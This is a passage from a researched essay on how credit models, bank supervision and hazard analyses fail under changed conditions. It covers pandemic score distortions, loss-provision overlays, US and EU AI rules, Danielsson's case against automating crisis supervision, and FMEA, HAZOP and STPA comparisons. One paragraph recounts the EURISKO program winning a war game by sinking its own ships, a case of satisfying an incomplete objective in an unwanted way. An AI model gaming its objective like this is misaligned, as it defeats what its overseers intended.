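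Lending picked up in 2021. People whose credit scores had recently jumped were using many of the new credit lines, according to a study by the credit bureau TransUnion reported in FA Magazine's *Credit scores got a boost in pandemic but lenders should be wary*. *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card Delinquency* (Sánchez and Mori, 2023) finds that the largest wave of people newly reaching a score of 600 came between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. Card arrears began to rise at the end of 2021. This timing is consistent with inflated scores leading to bad loans, but support payments were ending and living costs were rising in the same months, so the scores may explain only part of the rise in arrears.

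The distortion lasted much longer for student loans. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) estimated that the return of negative reporting, five years after the pause began, would affect more than nine million borrowers.

### How many models got worse

*The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports an August 2020 Bank of England survey of 26 banks, which held about 88 per cent of British bank assets. Nine of them, around 35 per cent, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The researchers thought rising unemployment and mortgage payment holidays were the likely reason, and noted that traditional models needed recalibrating too. The survey covered every use of machine learning, including fraud detection and customer service, and did not measure how much worse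 any model had become. It was also too early for a bank using a two-year definition of default to know how its loans from spring 2020 would turn out.

Credit models are hard to monitor because a bank can compare this month's applicants with last year's immediately but has to wait to see who defaults. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) examined Brazilian credit data and found that from early 2020 a larger share of the change was in the outcomes and in their relationship to borrowers' characteristics. A monitor that compared only the characteristics would have missed much of it. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests, which is sensible, but banks would still have to wait for defaults.

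During the pandemic, the British government let small firms apply for a Bounce Back Loan with no check on their creditworthiness, and it guaranteed lenders against the whole loss. Firms made more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. The scheme let lending continue when nobody could predict which firms would survive, but it moved all the risk to taxpayers.

### Newer models under changed conditions

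A model can still rank borrowers accurately by risk after its default probabilities have become wrong. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models on 134,804 loans made in 2013 through LendingClub, an American online lender, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. These models still ranked borrowers well, and models trained on 2016 loans did little better. But the default rate had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent, so the old models' probabilities were no longer accurate.

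That rise means the overall odds of default went up by about 64 per cent. If every borrower's odds rose by that much, a 10 per cent risk would become about 15 per cent and a 30 per cent risk about 41 per cent. The ranking of borrowers by risk would not change, but a lender with a 10 per cent cut-off would approve some people whose actual risk was well above it. Shoeibi and colleagues largely removed the error by shifting all the probabilities together, but they used the actual 2016 default rate, which a lender in 2016 could not have known.

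Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tried to give a model information about the economy in advance. The model keeps a running measure of each borrower's debts or arrears that gives older months less weight. If 90 per cent of the measure carries over each month, an event six months ago keeps 53 per cent of its weight; at 80 per cent, it keeps 26 per cent. Tan let two public economic series adjust carry-over rates like these, trained the model on mortgages from a boom and tested it on mortgages from a crisis, when defaults were seven times as common.

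Supplying the two series as ordinary inputs made the predictions worse, but using them to adjust the running measure helped. AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, rose by 0.006 to 0.013 in the confirmatory test, on loans from the American mortgage company Freddie Mac. The gain is small but appeared in all five repetitions. It was weaker on pandemic loans. For Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's larger counterpart, it was a quarter to a third of the crisis gain, and for Freddie Mac it appeared in only one of two comparisons. Payment holidays had also altered the default records for the pandemic loans, so those results can't show whether the model identified the people who were really unable to pay.

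Frequent retraining works better when the outcome is visible immediately. For Chinese corporate bonds, *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) predicted credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand from riskier companies. Models retrained on a rolling six-month window outperformed a traditional rating model throughout 2020–2022. Consumer lenders have no equivalent to these spreads, which markets set continuously and payment holidays don't hide.

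### Testing the manual adjustments

Many banks corrected their models by hand. IFRS 9, an accounting standard used in Europe and many other countries, requires banks to set money aside for expected losses on loans. *Capturing Emerging and Novel Risks in Credit Loss Provisioning* (2025) distinguishes in-model adjustments, which change a model's data or settings, from post-model adjustments, or overlays, which change the result. For example, if a model predicts losses of £100 million but does not account for restaurant closures, managers might add £30 million. Jennings (2020) wrote in *COVID-19*, a June article for the accounting firm PwC, that the pandemic had increased the need for overlays.

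Provisions surged in the first year of the pandemic, according to Damyanova and Lozano (2025) of S&P Global. In the United States, at least, the expected wave of defaults did not follow, and Sánchez and Mori describe default rates as unusually low throughout the recession and recovery. This does not prove that managers judged badly. If they had thought losses of £50 million and £250 million equally likely, the right provision would have been £150 million, which would have been £100 million off in either case. The government support was also new, so managers had as little precedent to draw on as the models did.

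Damyanova and Lozano report, however, that managers' judgements varied so much that investors struggled to compare banks. The European Central Bank reviewed the practice and sent numerous findings to individual banks, according to its *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). Better Regulation (2024) summarises the review as finding that many banks adjusted too little, or not at all, for new kinds of risk.

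Other banks kept their adjustments for a long time, and d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) found that some in the euro area still held them at 50 to 60 per cent of their pandemic peak. The consultancy warned that this left room to manage earnings, since a bank that releases a reserve reports a higher profit. Banks may have good reasons to keep these reserves. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* notes that war in Ukraine and high energy prices followed the pandemic. But if a bank keeps a reserve after its justification changes, an outsider can't easily tell whether the bank is being cautious or keeping the reserve to manage its earnings.

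People did better than the models in one respect, because they knew that the records no longer indicated what they had before. I see much less evidence that they knew how large the correction should be. To find out, a bank would have to record the reason, size and expected end of each adjustment and later compare the adjustment with losses on the loans it covered.

### American guidance since April 2026

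In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to examine a model's design, compare its output with real outcomes and monitor it as products, customers, data and markets change. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, it suggests testing that judgement against outcomes as well.

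In 2020, comparing predictions with recorded defaults would have been misleading. A model that predicted defaults from job losses would have looked too pessimistic, and the bank might have recalibrated it downwards. The advice to monitor whether data are still relevant is more useful here because it gives staff reason to ask what "current" means. The guidance also warns about data that several models share. When many lenders use the same credit records, a change in reporting can mislead them all at once, a common-cause failure like the surge at Forsmark.

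Banks do not have to follow this guidance, which is mainly for those with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

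The April text excludes generative AI and AI agents, which can act on their own. The OCC issued a separate framework for these in November 2026, under the name "Super Intelligence". Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that examiners may look more closely at real-time credit decisions and consider whether a bank can reverse them. The framework adds no requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the April principles still apply to other models, so a bank that adds an AI agent to a conventional credit model has to consult both documents.

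Examiners had already begun asking how banks use AI in lending and whether they have "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. A kill switch can stop new approvals, and most applicants can wait a day for a person to decide. But like the kill functions in trading, it cannot undo what the system has already done, so existing loans stay on the books.

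### Foreseeable risks and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding and classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Makers of these high-risk systems must manage risks, test the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Lenders must monitor the systems in use. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

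The Act requires makers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means using a system in a way that people could expect but that falls outside its intended purpose, such as an employer screening job applicants with a credit model. The failure of 2020 was different because lenders used their models as intended, while governments changed what the records meant.

A separate duty fits better, under which makers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in normal use. It is debatable whether this would have covered payment holidays before 2020. American lenders had paused mortgage payments after hurricanes, but never across a whole country. Japanese courts had similar trouble deciding whether TEPCO should have foreseen the tsunami. The risk of payment holidays has been foreseeable since 2020, so the duty now covers a repeat of the pandemic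 better than it covers an unfamiliar shock. The Act also requires makers to collect data after release and reassess the risks, which depends less on foresight, but in 2020 those data would have included the misleading default records.

Human oversight under the Act means that trained people can interpret the output, notice anomalies, override a result and stop the system. They must also stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on a machine. In 2020 an employee checking one application would have seen a clean record and a good score, and so no reason to override the result. If 50 employees checked 10,000 applications a day, each would also have less than two and a half minutes per case.

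Somebody comparing thousands of accounts with local job losses would have had a better chance of noticing that too few people were missing payments. Lenders should therefore give that person the authority to change the cut-off for all applicants. The history of overlays suggests limiting that authority by having each change expire on a set date unless somebody justifies it again. An expiry date would also have caught the emergency setting that Citigroup left in place for two years.

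## Whether bank supervision can be automated

Jon Danielsson, an economist who co-directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and several co-authors have argued that software can take over much of the routine supervision of banks but is poorly suited to a crisis. An authority that protects a whole banking system may see one crisis in a generation, whereas lenders whose models failed in 2020 still had data on millions of loans to build better models.

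### Checking banks and protecting the system

In routine supervision, which economists call microprudential, examiners check that each bank follows the rules. They look for fraud, mistreated customers, false reports and too little capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and past profits, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Macroprudential supervision is meant to prevent crises in which many banks get into trouble together, and to manage those that still happen.

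The two tasks provide very different amounts of experience to learn from. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, estimate that banks abuse clients daily, while a large bank fails about five times a century and a global crisis occurs once or twice a century. Software can learn the routine task from many similar cases. The rules rarely change while it is making a decision, and most mistakes are easy to correct.

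### Why crises are hard to specify

Systemic financial crises are rare. According to Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. Combining the 38 members would give about 38 crisis years in 43 years, but many of those would belong to a single event, such as the 2008 crisis.

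Banking crises differ in detail, but their general causes recur: banks borrow heavily, everyone wants the safest assets at once, and nobody knows which other banks are sound. Before 2008, American lenders issued risky mortgages under state supervision and sold them to investment banks under federal supervision. An insurer covered the resulting securities through a London subsidiary, and municipalities across Europe bought them. Each authority had part of the information, but nobody combined it.

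The size of the losses did not indicate the danger either. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the journal version of the earlier paper, consider an extreme case in which half the borrowers in the $1.2 trillion market for these mortgages default and lenders recover half the money, for a loss of $300 billion. The stock market crash of October 1987 cost American investors about $600 billion in a day but had almost no effect on the wider economy. A model that ranked events by the size of the loss would have wrongly rated the 1987 crash as more dangerous than the mortgage defaults.

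An objective such as "keep the financial system stable" does not specify which losses to accept or who should bear them. Governments decide that during a crisis, and sometimes change the law to do it, as Switzerland did for Credit Suisse in 2023. Software with an incomplete objective may satisfy it in a way nobody wanted. In the early 1980s, a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre, a tactic human admirals would reject without needing a rule against it.

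Banks change their behaviour in response to supervision. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Some of the banks with the highest reported capital before 2008 failed because they had found ways to report more capital than they could use to absorb losses. Supervisory software might be easier to exploit than a human supervisor. The law requires it to treat banks consistently, so it can't vary its answers at random, and a bank could keep submitting versions of a deal until one passed.

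The rarity of crises handicaps people as well, and nearly everyone missed the one in 2008. Daníelsson and colleagues accept this, but they rest their case for human control more on officials' ability to revise their aims during a crisis and borrow ideas from elsewhere. Sweden did so in 1992, when it separated its banks' bad loans from the good ones. But these papers mostly describe improvisations that succeeded, and a fair comparison with software would include those that made matters worse. Newer general-purpose models may also narrow the gap between software and people.

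### Ten banks under one limit

Danielsson and the economist Hyun Song Shin distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system, such as an asteroid hitting the City of London, from endogenous risk, which arises within it, such as the risk that traders' programs created in May 2010. Banks can create endogenous risk even when they all obey the rules.

Suppose ten banks each hold £100 billion of the same bonds, paid for with £5 billion of capital and £95 billion of borrowed money. A rule limits each bank's assets to 20 times its capital. The price of the bonds then falls by 1 per cent. Each bank now has assets of £99 billion and capital of £4 billion, so it may hold only £80 billion of bonds and has to sell £19 billion.

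Suppose that every £100 billion of sales lowers the price of the bonds by half a per cent. If only one bank had to sell, its £19 billion would lower the price by less than a tenth of a per cent, and it would end with capital of about £3.9 billion. But all ten banks have to sell, and their combined £190 billion lowers the price by 0.95 per cent. The banks then lose money on the bonds they still hold, which puts them over the limit again. In the table, each sale goes through before the price falls.

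| Round | Each bank's capital before selling | Bonds each bank must sell | Fall in price from all ten sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.0bn | £19.0bn | 0.95% |
| 2 | £3.2bn | £14.4bn | 0.72% |
| 3 | £2.8bn | £8.9bn | 0.44% |
| 4 | £2.5bn | £4.7bn | 0.23% |

When the selling stops, the price has fallen about 3.5 per cent and each bank has £2.3 billion of capital left. An examiner of any one bank would find that it had followed the rule promptly. Software that enforced the limit every minute would only make the banks sell sooner.

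An authority could stop this by suspending the limit after the first fall. Nobody would have to sell, and every bank would keep its £4 billion. But if the price had fallen because the borrowers behind the bonds could not pay, suspending the limit would let weak banks run up larger losses. The price and the banks' accounts look the same in both cases, so the authority needs other evidence of why the price fell.

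### Prompt corrective action and Silicon Valley Bank

Some supervisory decisions have been nearly automatic for decades. In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. This practice, called forbearance, made the eventual losses much larger. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which ties compulsory measures to a bank's capital.

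Among other requirements, a bank in the rule's top category must have total capital of at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which count safe assets at less than full value. Its leverage ratio, which compares capital with all assets at full value, must be at least 5 per cent. If the first ratio falls below 8 per cent or the second below 4 per cent, the bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on growth. If its tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2 per cent of total assets, supervisors normally have to close it within 90 days.

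Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023 without triggering any of these measures. It had taken in large deposits during the pandemic and bought long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let a bank record bonds at their original cost if it intends to keep them until they are repaid. At the end of 2022, SVB reported total capital of about 16 per cent of risk-weighted assets and a leverage ratio of about 8 per cent. On 8 March it announced a loss of $1.8 billion from selling other bonds. That loss would still have left its leverage ratio at about 7 per cent. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day.

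The bonds recorded at original cost had about $15 billion of uncounted losses, while the parent company's equity was about $16 billion. If the rule had counted those losses in full, ignoring tax, equity would have fallen to about half a per cent of assets, well below the level for closing a bank. Such a rule would have been hard on other banks too, because American banks had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on bonds at the time, and many of those bonds would eventually repay in full. If a rule had made these banks all sell bonds at once to restore their ratios, it could have set off the spiral in the ten-bank example.

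Human supervisors had seen problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) that the ratios did not show. The Federal Reserve's review (2023) found that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify. Examiners noted problems with its management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. Staff had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement that never reached the bank. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, said that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

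SVB had also faced lighter requirements since the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules for banks of that size. According to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review says stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient. The review also attributes the failure partly to a shift in supervisory policy that discouraged examiners from being assertive. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls such conclusions the review's most interesting and most nebulous.

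The SVB case fits Danielsson's argument only in part. He and Uthemann call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, but SVB's examiners had recorded the bank's main weakness and their organisation was slow to act. An automatic rule could speed up the response, for example by sending any serious finding to the enforcement staff after six months unless a senior official gave written reasons for a delay. The rule would not need to identify the danger, but it might make examiners more reluctant to call a finding serious.

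### Simple measures and complex ones

An automatic rule also needs a measure that picks out weak banks. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, argued in August 2012 that simple measures did this better than complex ones. His speech *The dog and the frisbee*, written with Vasileios Madouros, compared about a hundred of the world's largest banks, using their accounts from the end of 2006. The simple leverage ratio reliably distinguished the banks that later failed from those that survived, but risk-weighted capital ratios did not.

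Two banks with the same leverage ratio can have different risk-weighted ratios. In a hypothetical example, each bank has £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, so both have a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. The first holds ordinary business loans, which count in full, so its risk-weighted ratio is also 4 per cent. The second holds mortgage securities, which count at a fifth of their value, so its risk-weighted ratio is 20 per cent. If the securities are as risky as the loans, the risk-weighted ratio makes the second bank look five times as strong as it is. Large banks calculated many such weights with their own models, from short records that contained no severe crisis.

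Defenders of risk weights answered that a leverage limit alone would encourage banks to take more risk, because it requires the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan that pays more interest. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, raised this objection in a 2013 discussion paper and kept both measures, with the leverage ratio as a backstop. That seems a sensible compromise, since banks can exploit either measure more easily on its own.

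Haldane's evidence also has limits. His hundred banks went through the same crisis, so they are weaker evidence than a hundred failures at different times would be. Many of them had not faced a binding leverage limit in 2006, and by Goodhart's argument the leverage ratio may predict failure less well once banks have to manage it. SVB would have passed on both ratios. Neither measures its weaknesses, which were how it valued its bonds and how quickly its depositors could leave. Danielsson and Uthemann nevertheless note that authorities have since moved away from banks' internal models and towards simple capital buffers.

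### Six criteria for using AI

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding whether an authority should use AI for a task. Their ratings for routine supervision and for crisis work differ widely.

| Criterion | Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Failure of a large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data to learn from? | Ample | Rare |
| Can the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Fully |
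| Are the objectives clear? | Clear | Complex |
| Who has the authority to decide? | One body | Several bodies |
| Can anyone assign responsibility for harm? | Mostly | Often not |
| How bad are the consequences of a mistake? | Small | Severe |

The criteria all favour automating a compliance check that compares the interest a bank charged its customers with the rate in their contracts. Software can learn from millions of accounts, and the contract gives the right answer. The supervisor can decide alone and can order a refund if the software is wrong or the bank appeals.

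On the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities had to decide whether to protect deposits above the insured limit of $250,000. Few past cases resembled it. The ordinary rule left those depositors exposed, but the law allowed an exception to prevent serious harm to the financial system. The exception needed approval from the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and from the Treasury Secretary, who had to consult the President. They had to weigh the danger of runs on other banks against the risk of encouraging large depositors to be careless in future. They chose to protect all depositors. No one can tell for certain from later data what would have happened otherwise, so even afterwards software would have had no correct answer to learn from.

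Most of the criteria describe the task rather than the technology, so a more capable model would not change the ratings much. It might learn from fewer cases, but it would still lack the President's authority. The harder problem in practice is that a task can move quickly from one column to another. SVB's supervision was still routine on the Wednesday, but by Sunday it had become a matter for the White House. An authority that automated routine supervision would need a way to detect such a change and bring in the people responsible for crisis decisions.

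### What supervisors use AI for

Most authorities have automated only routine work. The European Central Bank's 2024 account of its own tools describes Athena, which helps supervisors search and compare documents, and Heimdall, which reads the questionnaires that banks submit for new directors and flags points to examine. Staff still make the judgement about a bank. In the June 2024 revision of their 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that authorities seemed to use AI mainly for forecasting, basic text analysis and data processing, but the two described their evidence as anecdotal.

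In a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, two in ten regulators described their adoption of AI as advanced, less than half the rate among financial firms, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. Only 24 per cent collected data on how the industry was using AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Without such data, a regulator can't tell whether several banks have bought the same risk software.

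S&P Global (2026) interviewed officials at six supervisory authorities between December 2025 and March 2026 and found that poor data, shortages of skilled staff, inadequate computing and slow institutions were holding the authorities back. The company sells data and analysis to financial firms, so it has some interest in concluding that supervisors should invest more.

### The case for supervisors' own AI

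Automation could prevent some of the supervisory failures seen at SVB. Software can check a bank every day, apply the same threshold to well-connected and obscure banks, and send a warning letter without waiting for supervisors to agree. But a fault in a shared program can produce wrong judgments about every bank, not just the few that one poor examiner handles, much as the power surge at Forsmark threatened all four safety trains. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore advise authorities to use different software from the banks they supervise and to consult several suppliers on important questions.

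Danielsson has increasingly insisted that authorities need their own AI, though he has not withdrawn his warnings about it. In a commentary for the Systemic Risk Centre, he and Uthemann (2025) argue that periodic reports and inspections are too slow for banks whose software manages their cash, and that a crisis that once took weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. This is a forecast, and in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) acknowledged that AI had not yet caused any notable crisis and drew their examples from older trading algorithms.

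They want authorities to connect their systems directly to those of the banks. In the ten-bank example, the authority's software would send each bank's software a scenario in which the price of the bonds fell by 1 per cent. Each bank's software would report that the bank would sell £19 billion. The authority would add up the sales, estimate the further fall in price, and repeat the process with the new figure. After a few rounds, it would detect the spiral before anyone had sold a bond. The Bank of England ran a similar but slower exercise in 2024, in which firms could adjust their strategies as a simulated shock developed.

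Banks would have reasons to give misleading answers, for example by claiming that disaster will follow unless the authority rescues them. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest making this harder by putting the same question to several banks and varying the wording. They concede that the links may do little about the lack of data on extreme events. Even an honest answer describes only what a bank's software would do under its present instructions, which managers may override when the bank's survival is at stake.

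Their other main proposal is a lending or buying facility that starts automatically. Suppose the central bank has promised to buy the ten banks' bonds at 1.5 per cent below their original price. The first round of sales now pushes the price down only to that floor, and the banks sell whatever else they must to the central bank. Each keeps about £3.6 billion of capital instead of £2.3 billion, while the central bank buys roughly £166 billion of bonds. If traders believe the promise, they have less reason to sell early, so the central bank may have to buy much less.

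Like the exposure limit that Knight Capital lacked, such a facility works without identifying the cause of a fall. But it fixes in advance a decision that, according to Danielsson's earlier argument, people should make during the crisis. If the bonds were really worth 10 per cent less, taxpayers would bear a loss that should have fallen on the banks and their investors. Banks that expected the support might also buy more of the bonds beforehand, a danger that Danielsson and Uthemann recognise in a badly designed scheme. A cap on purchases would limit the cost, though traders might then start selling as the total approached the cap.

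The 2019 paper said that society would need a kill switch for AI in finance, but by 2024 Danielsson and Uthemann thought one would be unworkable in most cases, because nobody could predict how the remaining systems would respond to the shutdown. They also doubt that keeping AI in an advisory role will preserve human control. Officials who have seen its advice succeed many times may feel unable to reject it in an emergency, especially if it presents the alternative as a disaster. A later VoxEU column says that people should check any advice that extrapolates beyond existing knowledge. For that check to work in a fast crisis, officials would need to practise rejecting the software's advice beforehand, in cases where it is wrong.

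## How engineers search for unlisted conditions, and how much they miss

The designers of a new machine have even less to learn from than bank supervisors, because the machine has not yet had any accidents. They rely on hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, carried out before the system is used. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that industry has more than 100 such methods, though analysts regularly use only a few. When researchers had two teams analyze the same process, each team missed much of what the other found. Engineers also test the finished machine, which can reveal hazards that nobody listed but cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough.

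### Three searches of one infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient's vein. A simple one might have a keypad, software that drives a motor, a sensor that detects air in the tube, an alarm and a battery. If a nurse sets it to 5 millilitres an hour and the drug contains 1 milligram per millilitre, the patient gets 5 milligrams an hour.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. The team lists them, asks how each could fail and works out how each failure would affect the patient. The battery could go flat while a porter moves the patient between wards, and the drug would stop. The air sensor could get stuck on "no air", and a bubble could reach the vein. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. If the stuck sensor scores 9, 2 and 8, the product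 is 144. The team deals with the highest products first.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* why this multiplication is unsound. The scores only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 is worse than 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 on both other scales gets the same product, 192, as one that scores 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others, although the second is much more severe. Adding one point of severity raises the first product by 64 and the second by only 24.

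HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, starts from deviations. The team chooses important quantities, such as the flow of the drug, and combines each with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". "No flow" suggests a closed clamp. "More flow" might suggest a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0, or the drug running in under its own weight after somebody takes the tube out of the pump. An FMEA could easily miss the last two because no part has broken.

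Nancy Leveson developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems that depend heavily on software. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that older methods assume accidents come from failed components, whereas modern systems can cause harm with every component working. STPA starts from commands. The team draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, it asks whether harm could follow if the controller:

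- does not give the command;
- gives it in the wrong situation;
- gives it too early, too late or out of order;
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

The team then looks for reasons the controller might do so, including an error about the system's state. The operators at Three Mile Island, for example, thought the relief valve was closed when it was stuck open.

For the pump, the command "run at 5 millilitres an hour" is unsafe if the bag holds a more concentrated drug than the software is set for. Suppose a nurse replaces the empty bag with one containing 4 milligrams per millilitre and nobody updates the setting. The patient now gets 20 milligrams an hour, four times the intended dose. Every part works and the flow rate is correct, so an analysis of parts would probably miss the danger. A HAZOP would find it only if the team had chosen concentration as one of the quantities to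 examine.

### What one team finds and another misses

In an earlier study, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two hospital teams carry out separate failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) of the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways the process could fail | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
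| Causes of failure | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were most serious. A hospital that relied on either team would have spent its money differently.

In their 2012 paper, Shebl and colleagues compared the two lists with three years of the hospitals' incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the teams had listed and nine were not. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. Hospital staff surely knew that patients sometimes miss a dose, but the teams may have overlooked this because they worked through the steps of giving the drug, which don't include leaving a dose out. The HAZOP guide word "no" or STPA's question about a missing command might have prompted them to consider omitted doses.

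*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Five staff spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion, and five others in similar jobs spent six hours on a healthcare version of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The "what if" group listed 61 risks, 33 of which had no match in the FMEA group's list. The FMEA group listed 72, of which 42 had no match in the "what if" group's list. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious had a full match in the "what if" group's list.

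The researchers used the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many risks neither group had found. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking a first catch, releasing it and checking what share of a second catch is marked. The FMEA group found about 37 per cent of the risks on the other list, counting partial matches as half. If the 72 risks it found were also 37 per cent of all risks, the total would be about 195 (72 ÷ 0.37). A corrected formula gave 190. The two lists together contained about 110 different risks, so by this estimate about 80 were on neither.

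That estimate is probably too low. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that all risks are equally easy to find, but some risks are obvious to everyone. Both groups also had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram, which covered only activities under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between services, and these were largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries. However, the count of 190 depends partly on how finely people divide risks, because one person may list as three risks what another lists as one.

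Experiments comparing FMEA with STPA have given mixed results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner asked 21 students to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students also used fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. On average, STPA produced 44 per cent of all the safety requirements that anyone found, FMEA 33 per cent and fault trees 23 per cent. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Per hour of work, STPA produced only slightly more than FMEA, about 23 per cent of the requirements compared with 21. These percentages overstate each method's success, because the total leaves out any requirement that all the students missed.

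Sulaman, Beer and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system. Teikari, in a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. The evidence seems to favour combining methods over relying on any one of them. It also suggests using separate teams, since results from two teams using the same method can differ as much as results from two methods.

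But each analysis takes time. According to Westgard, published healthcare FMEAs averaged eight 90-minute meetings of eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes another hospital trial, in which staff proposed 19 topics in six months, completed eight analyses and abandoned seven for lack of time.

### Language models as analysts

Language models could reduce that cost. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes free software in which models carry out parts of an STPA. Its developers tested it on analyses that engineers and researchers had made of real systems, and reported "a high degree of accuracy". If accuracy here means agreement with the human analysis, the result shows that a model can reproduce much of what people found, but not whether it would find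 what they missed.

Researchers have also begun to ask how to check the model's work, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes an analysis that validates itself. This may remove contradictions and blank entries, but a model that missed a hazard once may well miss it again. Comparing its analysis with later incidents, as in the antibiotics study, would be a stronger test. The incidents would have to be more recent than the model's training data, or the model might recall them.

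### Why a full table can still omit a hazard

A team has finished an FMEA when every part has an entry, a HAZOP when it has considered every quantity with every guide word, and an STPA when it has asked every question about every command. A reviewer can check for blank entries, but would need a more complete list to check whether any relevant parts, quantities or commands are missing.

Suppose a mobile phone next to the pump disturbs its air sensor. If nobody has drawn the phone on the diagram, none of STPA's questions will cover it. The team can add the phone, but somebody can always think of another condition, as with McCarthy's rowing boat. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, no known method completely defines a car's operating domain either.

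### What a run of successes can show

Testing does not require a list of hazards. If somebody runs the pump 3,000 times, a failure may appear whether or not anyone predicted its cause. Suppose the chance of failure, p, is the same in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95 per cent upper bound the value of p at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

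p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

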